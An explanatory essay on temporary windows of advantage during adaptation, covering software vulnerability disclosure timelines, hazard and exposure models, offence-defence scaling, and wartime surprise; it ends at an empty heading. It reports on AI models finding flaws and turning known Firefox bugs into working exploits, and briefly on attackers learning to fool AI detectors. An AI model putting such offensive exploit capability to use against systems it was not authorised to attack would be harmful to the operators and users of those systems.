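# Temporary windows of advantage while the other side adapts

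## What is a temporary window of advantage?

A temporary window of advantage is the period in which one side in a conflict can use a new means of attack that the other side has not yet adjusted to. New weapons, new diseases and flaws in computer programs all create such windows. People who study catastrophic risk care about them because a new means of attack may do its worst damage before defenders catch up, even where defence is easier in the long run. Software offers the most precisely dated examples.

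Apache ActiveMQ is a program that companies use to pass messages between their other programs. Around 2013, its developers introduced a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine hosting it. Naveen Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, found the flaw in early 2026 with the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The attacker needs a login on most versions, but as Sunkavally (2026) notes in *10 Minutes with Claude*, many installations still use the default user name and password, both "admin".

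Horizon3.ai reported the ActiveMQ vulnerability to the Apache project on 22 March, and Apache released a corrected version on 30 March. The public notice followed on 6 April (Openwall, 2026). Three days later, Help Net Security's *Claude helps researcher dig up decade-old Apache ActiveMQ RCE vulnerability* (2026) reported no sign of attacks. By 20 April, three weeks after the fix came out, attacks were under way. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet every day, found more than 6,400 addresses still vulnerable, according to its *Media Coverage* page.

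| Step | ActiveMQ | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw introduced | around 2013 | anyone who happened to find it |
| Flaw found and reported | 22 March 2026 (report) | Horizon3.ai and Apache |
| Fix released | 30 March | operators who update; attackers who compare old code with new |
| Flaw disclosed | 6 April | everyone |
| Attacks known | some time between 9 and 20 April | |
| Fix installed | machine by machine; over 6,400 addresses still vulnerable on 20 April | |

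Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because the difference between the old code and the new shows where the flaw was. In open-source software that difference often sits in public view for a while before anyone announces a problem. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws for which the correction was available on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 97.1% of them the developers had put the correction into the public code before the entry appeared, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. (Those are flaws with a link to public code, so the figures can't stand for closed software.)

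The steps can also come in a worse order, with a flaw becoming public before a fix exists. A flaw in Zimbra, a mail and collaboration suite, became public on 26 June 2026, but Zimbra's maker did not release a fix until 20 July (Zorz, 2026, *Unpatched Zimbra servers are falling to CVE-2026-73570 attacks*). For those 24 days, operators had only a temporary workaround. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has released a fix, and an n-day is a flaw whose fix exists but is not yet installed everywhere. The Zimbra flaw was a zero-day until 20 July and has been an n-day since. Some writers use "zero-day" only for flaws that nobody has discovered, in which case neither term applies to the Zimbra flaw during those 24 days.

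### When the window opens and when it closes

For a single defender the window runs from the day attackers have a working attack to the day that defender has protection. Call the first date $A$ and the second $P$. The window is then

$$W = \max(0,\; P - A).$$

A related quantity is the adaptation lag, the time one side needs to adjust to a new means, counted from when it could first know of it to when it has the adjustment in use. If $K$ is the date when the defender could first know, the lag is $P - K$, and while the window is open

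$$W = (P - K) - (A - K).$$

The window is the defender's lag minus the time attackers needed after the news came out, $A - K$. For example, an ActiveMQ operator who heard of the flaw on 6 April and updated on 30 April had a lag of 24 days. Attackers seem to have needed between 3 and 14 days, so the window lasted between 10 and 21 days. If attackers knew of the flaw before the news came out, as with a true secret, $A - K$ is negative and the window is longer than the lag.

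Sometimes there is no window. On 17 November 2026 the makers of Java, a widely used programming language, fixed a flaw that had shipped in January 2023. Researchers published a technical explanation 13 minutes after the fix. GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026) recorded no attempts to exploit the flaw in the first three and a half hours, which is too short to prove much. But an attacker has to tailor the attack to each application, which takes time, so an operator who updated on the first evening may well have had $P$ earlier than $A$.

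All these dates are biased because $A$ is the date of the first attack that somebody noticed. Attackers may have been ready earlier, and nobody can rule out that someone quietly found the ActiveMQ flaw during the 13 years before.

Each defender has its own value of $P$, so the window for the whole group closes gradually. The slowest defenders can take weeks to update, as happened with Zimbra. Poland's computer emergency team reported attacks in mid-August, about four weeks after the fix. Shadowserver counted 155 compromised servers on 20 August and at least 274 by 24 August. At least 8,200 servers had still not installed the update, but Zorz points out that the attack works only on servers with an optional component switched on, so the number at risk was smaller.

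Exposure is a way of putting the whole gradual closing into one number: the share of targets still unprotected at a given time, added up over the time in which attackers can strike. With $u(t)$ for that share,

$$E = \int_{A}^{\infty} u(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose attacks begin 10 days after a fix is released. In one industry, 40% of machines are unprotected on day 10. That share falls in a straight line to 10% by day 30, and the remaining machines are updated that night. An average of 25% are unprotected over 20 days, so exposure is 5 days per machine. In another industry, nobody updates until day 15, when everybody does, so all machines are unprotected for 5 days and exposure is again 5 days per machine. An attacker who needs only one unprotected target would much prefer the first industry, where some machines remain unprotected for 20 days rather than 5. Exposure measures expected damage well when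 the harms are many and small. For one large harm, the date on which the last important target is protected can matter more.

### Snapshot, transition and long-run balance

Arguments about whether a technology favours attackers usually concern the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, normally judged after both sides have adjusted. The political scientist Robert Jervis started this line of theory in 1978 to assess how likely states are to fight. If defending is easy and attacking is hard, neither side gains much by striking. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the soldiers' rule of thumb that an invader needs a force three times the defender's, then shows that the balance is harder to define in computing. Writers there have used the term for the money each side spends, the damage done,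 one state's power to coerce another, and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn concludes that a single verdict is probably neither feasible nor very useful, and that it is better to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance.

Correctly predicting which side will win in the long run does not tell us what happens before then. Consider the ActiveMQ flaw and a flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites use. Defence eventually wins completely in both cases, because a machine with the fix is permanently safe from that attack. But attackers took at least three days after disclosure to reach ActiveMQ, and at most two to reach React.

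React's makers responded to a security flaw about as quickly as they could have. According to React (2025), an outside researcher reported the flaw on 29 November 2025. The team had a fix on 1 December and began arranging temporary protection with hosting companies, then published the fix and disclosed the flaw together on 3 December. Five days later, ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025) reported more than 77,000 addresses without the fix and at least 30 compromised organisations. The long-term outcome was settled throughout, but an operator could not have used it to judge the situation that week.

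The opposite mistake is to look only at who is ahead today, which doesn't show how fast the lead is changing. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which Anthropic researchers had asked Opus 4.6 and a newer model, Mythos Preview, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. Anthropic's March statement was accurate when it was made but almost useless as a guide to the next few months.

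The transition from today's balance to the long-run one depends partly on choices. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes the cyber balance as dynamic and ties it to who gets access to the models, what research gets funded, and what standards apply. It also notes that defenders can be slower to adopt AI tools because a hospital or power company first needs assurance that a tool is reliable, which attackers can do without, and there is no standard way to provide that assurance.

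### Why the temporary period might matter most

The central claim is that a later defensive advantage does not undo an irreversible catastrophe that happens during the window.

This happened on a small scale in the React attacks. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs the attacks on one server. The first intruders arrived on the afternoon of 5 December, two days after disclosure, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Over the next two days, others added several hidden entrances. The operator found out late on 7 December, 54 hours after the first break-in, because a user reported that somebody had replaced the website with a warning to install the fix. Installing it then would have closed the original hole but left the hidden entrances open, so JPCERT/CC advises operators to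 look for intruders as well as update.

That operator could still wipe the server and rebuild it, and most harm from software flaws is similarly reversible. Lohn reports that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, though an attack could in principle set off a disaster in some other domain. Where people can repair the damage, a bad month during the transition has to be weighed against the better years that follow, and the long-run balance may well matter more. The claim is strong only where recovery is impossible, as with a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. Even there, it doesn't show that the window is more dangerous than everything after it, because a short period of high risk can carry less total risk than a long period of low risk. The totals depend on the yearly risk in each period and how long each lasts.

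Carlini and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI and computer security. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers once security reaches a new equilibrium, but write that the transition "may be tumultuous" however carefully companies release the models. In their conclusion, they write more firmly that the period "will be fraught". Anthropic sells access to these models, so it has a commercial interest, for different reasons, in both the forecast that things will turn out well and the warning that its newest product is powerful enough to disrupt the whole field. However, the company held Mythos Preview back from general sale and gave it first to selected defenders, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

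Carlini and colleagues support the optimistic half of their forecast mainly with the precedent of fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would run them too. Attackers did, but fuzzers still became a standard tool of defence. The precedent is fair, but it is only one case, and Mythos Preview differs from a fuzzer in an important respect, since it can both find a crash and turn it into an attack, a step that fuzzers leave to a person. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how long the transition will last, which makes their forecast hard to act on.

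How long a window lasts depends partly on how companies release their models. A company that finds criminals using a model on its own servers can cut them off, which may end their advantage. A company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, the window closes only when defenders adapt. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and this kind of wide availability.

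AI policy writers already use "adaptation lag", in a looser sense than the one above. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for safety and governance measures falling behind quickly changing capabilities. Governments can limit the harm only if they hear of a dangerous capability well before it spreads. When the paper appeared, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and could not track what companies were running internally. Developers may also be unable to test new safeguards as fast as new risks appear. The paper describes the lag as arguably already a problem.

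Clymer and colleagues worry most about a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves to catastrophic capability within about a year. They estimate that most safety practices would take more than two years to prepare, so if preparation began only when the rapid improvement did, defenders would be at least a year late. Both figures are rough judgements, and Clymer and colleagues say it is highly uncertain whether such rapid improvement will happen at all. Subtracting one time from the other is the right way to estimate the delay, but the calculation needs measured values instead of guesses.

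The remaining questions are how fast each side adapts and how AI changes the difference between their speeds. Records from war, software, disease and encryption bear on the first question, though their quality is uneven. AI could shorten attackers' preparation, since turning a published fix into a working attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks and Mythos Preview has done it without help. It could also shorten defenders' lag by finding flaws before attackers do and writing the repairs. The 6,400 ActiveMQ addresses are a reason for caution about this second effect. AI helped find that flaw and a fix was ready eight days after the report, but three weeks later thousands of operators had yet to install it.

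## When does the temporary period matter more than the final balance?

Comparing a short dangerous period with a long, safer one means adding up the risk in each. The standard tool is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the probability of a catastrophe by time $T$ is

$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

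The integral is the total hazard. When the total hazard is small, it nearly equals the probability (a total hazard of 0.10 gives a probability of 9.5%), but the probability stays below 100% however large the total hazard gets.

Suppose the hazard is $h_w$ during a window of length $W$ and drops to $h_{\text{later}}$ once defenders have adjusted. The window contributes more than everything after it when

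$$h_w W > h_{\text{later}}\,(T - W).$$

In an invented example, the hazard of catastrophe is 5% a year during a 2-year window and 0.1% a year for the next 48 years. These add up to 0.10 and 0.048, so the probability of catastrophe within 50 years is about 13.8%, and about two thirds of it comes from the window. If the later hazard is 0.5% a year instead, a year inside the window is still ten times as dangerous as a year after it, but the later years add up to 0.24, more than twice the window's contribution.

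| Probability of catastrophe in 50 years (illustrative) | Later hazard 0.1% a year | Later hazard 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-year window at 5% a year | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Window halved to 1 year | 9.4% | 25.5% |
| Later hazard halved | 11.7% | 19.7% |

Shortening the window by one year does more good than halving the hazard for the following half-century if the later hazard is the lower one, but much less if it is the higher one. The two periods contribute equally at a later hazard of about 0.21% a year. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an unprecedented catastrophe precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.5%, so the formula mostly shows what someone must believe to think the window matters more. The hazard rate also has to account for the chance that someone chooses to act, since a state with a temporary military advantage may never use it.

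The choice of $T$ matters too. With a later hazard of 0.1% a year, the window contributes more than half of the total only until year 102. Any constant later hazard, however small, eventually adds up to more than any window. Someone who cares about the whole future can therefore call the window decisive only if the later hazard falls fast enough for the total to stay finite.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk of catastrophe can rise with new technology, peak, and then decline. It also argues that faster technological progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The "window halved" row is a simple case of this. The paper allows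 for exceptions where policy fails badly or where the speed itself adds danger.

The second exception, a large one, depends on where the danger comes from. Hurrying through a window helps if the danger comes from the time people spend unprotected, but it may do nothing or make things worse if the danger comes from the steps they take to get through. A later version of the paper calls the first kind "state risk", which builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, and the second "transition risk", which comes with each step, such as a hazardous experiment. Ten experiments that each carry a 0.5% chance of disaster add about 5% whether they take two years or one. According to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing such experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged, and running them at a faster rate can increase it if the hazard rises more than proportionally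 with the rate. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), still concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

### Why windows of equal length differ in danger

A single hazard rate for the whole window hides a lot. Exposure, as defined earlier, counts how many targets are unprotected and for how long, but treats every day after the first attack alike. Attackers may be few at first and numerous later, or the other way round. Weighting the unprotected share $u(t)$ by the attackers' activity $a(t)$, in attempts per target per day, gives

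$$E_a = \int_0^\infty u(t)\,a(t)\,dt,$$

the expected number of attempts that reach an unprotected target, per target. The security writer Bruce Schneier described nearly the same quantity in Crypto-Gram (2001), his newsletter: draw the danger from a software flaw against time, and the "window of exposure" is the area under the graph. He added that the danger never gets back down to zero.

Suppose two flaws each leave some machines open to attack for 30 days. For the first flaw, operators protect 90% of machines on day 5 and the rest on day 30. For the second, they protect none until day 30. If attackers make one attempt per machine per day throughout, the weighted exposure is 7.5 attempts per machine for the first flaw and 30 for the second. If attackers have a working attack for the first flaw from the start but don't use it until day 5, its exposure falls to 2.5, one-twelfth of the second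 flaw's, even though both windows still last 30 days.

If every attempt on an unprotected machine has the same small chance of setting off a catastrophe, the total hazard of the window is that chance multiplied by $E_a$ and by the number of machines. This connects exposure to the hazard-rate formula. It fails where a few targets matter far more than the rest, because an average over all machines is a poor guide to when a power grid's operator installed the fix.

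Attack activity can also feed on itself, as when one group's success attracts others. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, built a model of this. Attackers find a flaw on their own at rate $\nu$, each active attacker draws in more, and each exploits the flaw at rate $\theta$ and then leaves. If arrivals outpace departures by $\kappa$ per attacker, the expected number of exploits by time $t$ is

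$$D(t) = \frac{\theta\nu}{\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\kappa t}-1}{\kappa} - t\right).$$

With the rates in the paper's main numerical example, a flaw that stays open for 10 units of time leads to about 9 exploits, and one open for 20 units leads to about 71, or about eight times as many.

In such a model, a flaw's average lifetime is a poor guide to the average number of exploits. In the same example, a flaw lasts 9 units of time on average, and one that lasted exactly that long would be exploited about 7 times. But the average number of exploits per flaw is 34, because a minority of long-lived flaws account for most of them. A defender who halved the typical repair time but left the slowest repairs alone would leave most of the problem unsolved. The rates are assumptions, and real attackers lose interest or run out. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest fades, and in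 that version this kind of growth cannot continue indefinitely.

### When windows keep opening

So far there has been one window followed by calm. In software a new flaw turns up while operators are still fixing the last one, and the same could become true of other technologies. If windows open independently at random at an average rate $\lambda$ and last $W$ on average, at least one is open for a share

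$$1 - e^{-\lambda W}$$

of the time. Two windows a year lasting three months each give $\lambda W = 0.5$, so at least one is open 39% of the time. Now let defenders adapt twice as fast while windows open three times as often. Six windows a year lasting six weeks each give $\lambda W = 0.75$, or 53%. Each window is shorter than before, but defenders spend more of the year with something open, and the average quiet spell between open periods shrinks from six months to two. With one new window a month, each lasting three months, at least one is open 95% of the time.

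The formula depends only on the average length of a window, so it holds even if most windows are short and a few are very long. But it assumes that windows open independently. If they open in bunches, because a new tool uncovers many flaws together, defenders spend more time with no windows open but have more to deal with at once when some are.

Frequent windows also change the earlier comparison between the window and the long run. Suppose that each open window carries a hazard of 5% a year. With two three-month windows a year, the hazard averages 2.5% a year. If this continues for 50 years, the probability of catastrophe is 71%. Each window is temporary, but the long-run hazard includes all the windows that will open, so someone who estimates $h_{\text{later}}$ by imagining a world in which defenders have adjusted to everything will put it far too low.

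Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat the open flaws in a system as a queue, which each flaw leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. If the arrival of flaws, the attacks and the patching all become four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws does not change, and attackers still exploit about 41% of flaws before they are patched. But four times as many flaws pass through the queue, so successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. A defender who keeps pace exactly therefore has the same backlog but suffers four times as many break-ins. If only the arrivals and attacks speed up, exploits rise to 13.23 per unit of time, and attackers exploit about two thirds of flaws before they are patched.

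They also compared their model with records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects. Very long repair times were much more common than a simple random process would produce, so large backlogs tend to persist. Bad periods therefore last longer than you might expect from the formula for independent windows, even where the formula gives the correct average.

Cosandal and colleagues reach a more alarming result about equal speed-ups. When they double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract one another, and the rates at which defenders find and patch flaws, the expected number of exploits per flaw goes from 34 to infinity, because a few flaws that go unfound for a long time draw so many attackers that the average has no finite value. But they keep fixed the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on, so the attacker population grows more than three times as fast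 as before, while defenders find flaws only twice as fast. If that fixed rate doubles too, the same formula gives fewer than 7 exploits per flaw. If new flaws also arrive twice as often, it gives 34 again, for twice as many flaws. Whether it helps for both sides to get faster depends on which of these rates change, so a forecast is of little use unless it specifies them.

### How the balance moves as both sides invest

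Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict, the extra investment often favours attack at first and defence later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and it is one of the main theoretical reasons to expect a dangerous period followed by a safer one.

Their simplest case is the search for software flaws. A system contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $x$ of them and the defender finds $y$, each at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

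$$Z = x\,\frac{N - y}{N}.$$

Suppose there are 10 flaws and both sides put in equal effort. When each side has found one, the attacker can expect 0.9 useful flaws, because the two have probably found different ones. The expected number is 2.5 when each has found five, then falls to 1.6 when each has found eight and to zero when both have found all ten.

A ground invasion works similarly in the model. The defender has to spread troops along the border, while the attacker can mass them at a few points. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, each side can place at most one unit of troops at any point, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker gets 0.8 units across the line. With three units each, 1.2 get across. With five each, none do, because the defender can then hold every point.

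Both cases assume that the defender can cover every opening and that defence wins wherever coverage is complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. Interceptors sometimes miss and interfere with one another, so if both sides add missiles, more of the attacker's will probably hit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may or may not meet it.

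The horizontal axis is investment, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say little about how long either side takes to move along it. They acknowledge in a footnote that their general model has a single round in which both sides apply everything at once. They suspect that adding rounds would leave the basic pattern intact, but they had not explored this in depth. The pattern may well survive, but the total harm could still vary enormously depending on how quickly both sides invest. If both sides raise their effort steadily from zero to ten flaws over ten years, the attacker holds an average of 1.7 useful flaws for ten years. If they do it in five years, the attacker holds the same average for half as long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about spending less time at each dangerous level.

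A delay on one side matters even more. If the defender is always three flaws behind, an attacker who has found five flaws has 4 useful ones, compared with 2.5 under equal effort. An attacker who has found all ten still has 3, compared with none under equal effort. The model also understates the attacker's advantage because it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, as with ActiveMQ, many operators stay vulnerable for weeks after a fix comes out.

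Garfinkel and Dafoe find that automated search for software flaws has an ambiguous short-term effect. More searching helps attackers when both sides find few flaws, but if both use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders. They are more optimistic about the long run, provided defenders find most flaws and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones. They close by noting that earlier theory mostly treated the offense-defense balance as constant within a technological era.

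Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, let capabilities build up over time instead. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, and their concern is AI-assisted attacks on banks and payment systems. The attacker's capability is $c$. The defender's stock of prevention, $p$, stands for dangerous openings that the defender has removed or hardened. In simplified units,

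$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,(\mu e^{-p} - \delta), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = b - \xi c,$$

and the hazard of an irreversible catastrophe is proportional to $c\,e^{-p}$. Capability grows at rate $\mu$ and decays at rate $\delta$, and it grows more slowly when prevention leaves less to exploit. The defender builds prevention at a constant rate $b$, while a more capable attacker opens new gaps at rate $\xi c$.

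These equations have one balance point, which is unstable. On one side of a dividing line, prevention gets ahead, the attacker's capability decays, and the hazard falls towards zero; on the other, the attacker opens gaps faster than the defender can close them, and the hazard grows without limit. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative settings that put the balance point at $c = 0.6$ and $p = 1.61$. Solving their equations with those settings shows that, for an attacker who starts at 0.3, the hazard falls towards zero if the defender starts with 0.8 of prevention but grows without limit if the defender starts with 0.6. The defender who starts with 0.6 would need about 1.3 units of time to build the missing 0.2 at its initial pace.

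If anything like this is right, the later hazard depends on what happens in the window, whereas the simple hazard formula treats it as fixed. In the model, a short delay at the start determines the long-run outcome, so the early period matters for more than the hazard it contains. But the model exaggerates how final an early loss would be, because its defender keeps building at the same rate while losing. A real government or bank would presumably spend more. Nagaraj and Lee say that their parameters are illustrative and that the attacker's growth rate is the biggest unknown.

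Much of the difference between the two accounts comes from whether attackers can keep creating new targets. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, defenders eventually win because the number of flaws or border crossings is fixed. Setting $\xi$ to zero in Nagaraj and Lee's equations has the same effect. Prevention then accumulates without limit, capability eventually decays from any starting point, and the only remaining question is how much harm occurs in the meantime.

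### Objections to the argument

The hazard formula treats every catastrophe as permanent, but societies have recovered from cyberattacks so far. Allowing for recovery reduces the window's relative importance only if recovery is more likely during the window than afterwards. If societies would recover from nine in ten of the events behind the 5% hazard, the irreversible hazard in the two-year window would total 0.01, well below the later total of 0.048. But if the later events are equally recoverable, both totals shrink by the same factor and the comparison does not change. There is some reason to expect recovery to be less likely during the window, since people facing a new kind of attack have no practice in cleaning up after it.

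Nagaraj and Lee distinguish reversible from irreversible harm more sharply than anyone else cited here. They argue that monitoring and quick response can limit reversible harm, but that only removing the dangerous possibility in advance reduces irreversible harm. The claim about irreversible harm follows almost directly from their assumption that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action in time. When a reviewer can intercept the action, for example by holding a large payment overnight, monitoring is more useful than they suggest.

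Attackers need time to learn too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of trained people has kept the number of cyberattacks well below the number of vulnerable companies. It cites earlier research in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. The definition of the window already subtracts the time attackers need.

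Slow attackers help only defenders who use the time to prepare. Murphy and Stone describe many companies that invest little in security until somebody breaks in, then sharply increase their spending. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If a company starts to adapt only when the attacks start, an extra year of preparation by attackers delays the window by a year without changing its length. Murphy and Stone also criticise the literature on the offence-defence balance for assuming that defenders will invest in time.

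The balance may also never settle. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives one reason, based on comparing how much the attacker and the defender each gain from an extra unit of AI investment. Before either has invested, the defender may gain more. But once the defender has deployed AI systems, the attacker can also gain by degrading them, for instance by learning to fool a detector, and this extra return grows with the defender's investment. An early defensive advantage can therefore erode as the defender invests more, which is roughly the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. The comparison is between marginal returns at a given moment, and where the two sides end up also depends on costs and on how each responds.

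If the balance never settles, there is no safe period to compare with the window, so it no longer makes sense to claim that the transition matters more than the final balance. The reasoning about lags still applies, because the long-run hazard is then the average over a series of windows, which depends on how often they open and how quickly defenders close them. The kind of defence they build also matters. In an example by Nagaraj and Lee, deleting a dangerous capability from a system costs 2 units once. Keeping detection level with the attacker's capability costs 5 in total if that capability stays constant and 50 if it grows at 9% per period, with future costs discounted at 10%. They point out that deletion and detection provide different kinds of protection, so the comparison doesn't make deletion a cheaper substitute. But deletion is permanent, whereas defenders have to catch up on detection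 again each time attackers improve.

The last objection is that surviving the window gains little if attackers still have the upper hand after everyone has adjusted. The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *High risk, low reward* that high levels of existential risk can greatly reduce the value of preventing any part of it. If the annual risk after the window is constant, the expected time until catastrophe is one divided by that risk, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% a year and 20 years at 5%. Eliminating a 9.5% chance of catastrophe during the window therefore adds about 95 expected years in the first case and less than 2 in the second.

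Thorstad also doubts that the hazard will become permanently low. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he questions whether more safety work would be enough to lower the risks, and whether real governments would choose the best policy even if it existed. He expects settling other planets to help little, since it would not protect people from bioterrorism or misaligned AI. These doubts count against the strongest version of the window argument, in which getting through one dangerous period secures a very long future.

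If the final balance is bad for defenders, a temporary advantage matters mainly for what they do with the time. With a hazard of 5% a year for 50 years, the probability of catastrophe is 91.8%. Making the first two years perfectly safe only lowers it to 90.9%. If defenders spend those two years finding a way to cut the later hazard to 0.1% a year, the probability falls to 4.7%.

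## How long has surprise lasted in war, and do states strike while it lasts?

Historians can often measure how long one side took to adapt to a new weapon, because its victims usually learn of it on the day it is first used. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French and Algerian soldiers who had no protection. The line broke along several kilometres. German infantry advanced a few kilometres and stopped, partly because their commanders had treated the attack as a trial and kept few reserves behind it, and Germany never took the town. When the Germans released gas against Canadian troops two days later, some of the Canadians held on by breathing through wet cloths. By 6 July, eleven weeks after the first attack, Britain had issued a chemically treated hood to its whole army in France.

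When Egypt crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973, its infantry carried the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile steered by wire, while a belt of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles limited Israeli air attacks. An Israeli tank attack on 8 October failed badly. Within days, Israeli tank crews had learned to watch for the launch, keep moving, and fire at the operator, who had to keep steering the missile until it hit. On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, and the Israelis destroyed more than 200 of them.

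The anti-aircraft missiles were harder to counter. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks, and it was mainly ground troops who relieved the air force, by crossing the canal on the night of 15 October and overrunning missile sites. The air force did not convincingly defeat such missiles itself until June 1982, when it used decoys, drones and jamming to destroy most of Syria's batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Egypt lost its military advantage within two weeks but kept a strip of the east bank, and the war strengthened its position in the negotiations that eventually returned the whole of Sinai.

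In Ukraine, the quickest cycles of adaptation involve radio and satellite signals, which an opponent can jam without building a new weapon. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later. Ukrainian assessments obtained by *The Washington Post* describe a similar collapse over months, so the six-week figure is best treated as rough.

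Drones that trail a thin glass fibre have kept their advantage longer. Russia began using them in 2024, and jamming doesn't work on them because the pilot's commands travel down the fibre. In 2025 both sides were hanging nets over supply roads and shooting at the drones with shotguns, which helped but left many targets exposed. After more than a year, there was still no complete defence against them. People who make or fly drones often say that each cycle of adaptation lasts a few weeks or months, which may be right for a change of radio frequency but is too short for fibre-optic drones.

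| New means | First workable answer | General or lasting answer | Gained meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, April 1915 | Wet cloths, 2 days | Treated hoods, 11 weeks | A few kilometres |
| Sagger missiles, October 1973 | New tank tactics, within days | About a week on that front | A foothold across the canal |
| Anti-aircraft missiles, October 1973 | Ground attack on the sites, about 10 days | Effective air attack, nearly 9 years | Cover for the crossing |
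| Excalibur shells, Ukraine | Jamming, 6 weeks by Patt's figures | Within months | A period of accurate fire |
| Fibre-optic drones, 2024 | Nets and guns, partial, by 2025 | None complete by the end of 2025 | Strikes on supply routes |

Changing tactics took days, supplying mass-produced equipment took weeks or months, and the one response that required redesigning an air force took years. These lags would be longer if measured from the first warning. A German deserter had described the gas cylinders about a week before Ypres, and Israel knew before the 1973 war that Egypt had Sagger missiles.

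### Why some armies recover faster

Meir Finkel, a colonel who ran the Israeli ground forces' doctrine department, tried to explain such differences in his book *On Flexibility* (2011). He doubts that armies can predict the next surprise, so he argues that they should prepare to recover from whatever comes. He says this requires a doctrine that tolerates dissent, a mix of weapons, commanders free to improvise, and a way to spread lessons quickly between units.

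*On Flexibility* (Marcus, 2014), a review of Finkel's book of the same name, lists seven cases of armies that recovered, or failed to recover, from surprise. Four are recoveries, by Germany from the Soviet T-34 tank and British radar-jamming foil, and by Israel in the 1973 war. The other three are failures: Britain against German armour, France in 1940, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Finkel ranks complete recovery with a counter-stroke highest, followed by neutralising the damage and then by only reducing it, and counts anything less as failure. Israeli tank crews did well in 1973 despite lacking a good mix of weapons, which Finkel credits to their habit of improvising without orders.

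Including failures makes the comparison much more informative than a list of successes. But seven cases can't separate the effects of flexibility from those of the other differences between these armies. France collapsed in about six weeks, so its failure may owe as much to how quickly Germany exploited the surprise as to how slowly French officers learned. It is also easy to call an army flexible once you know it recovered. Marcus wanted more cases from guerrilla wars, where armies have often adapted slowly.

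The foil case also shows how little a good recovery may be worth to those hit first. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of foil that swamped German radar, and lost 12 of 791 aircraft, about a quarter of their usual rate over that city. German fighters soon began hunting by the light of searchlights and fires, and a radar less affected by the foil spread over the following winter. On 30 March 1944 Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg. By Finkel's standard Germany recovered well. But the raids on Hamburg had killed more than 30,000 people in the first ten days. (Foil wasn't the only cause, since hot, dry weather fed the firestorm.)

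The table includes only famous cases, which biases it toward surprises that worked. Historians write far less about new weapons that broke down or met a ready opponent than about Ypres or the Sagger. The typical new weapon probably gives a shorter advantage than those in the table, or none.

### Do closing windows cause wars?

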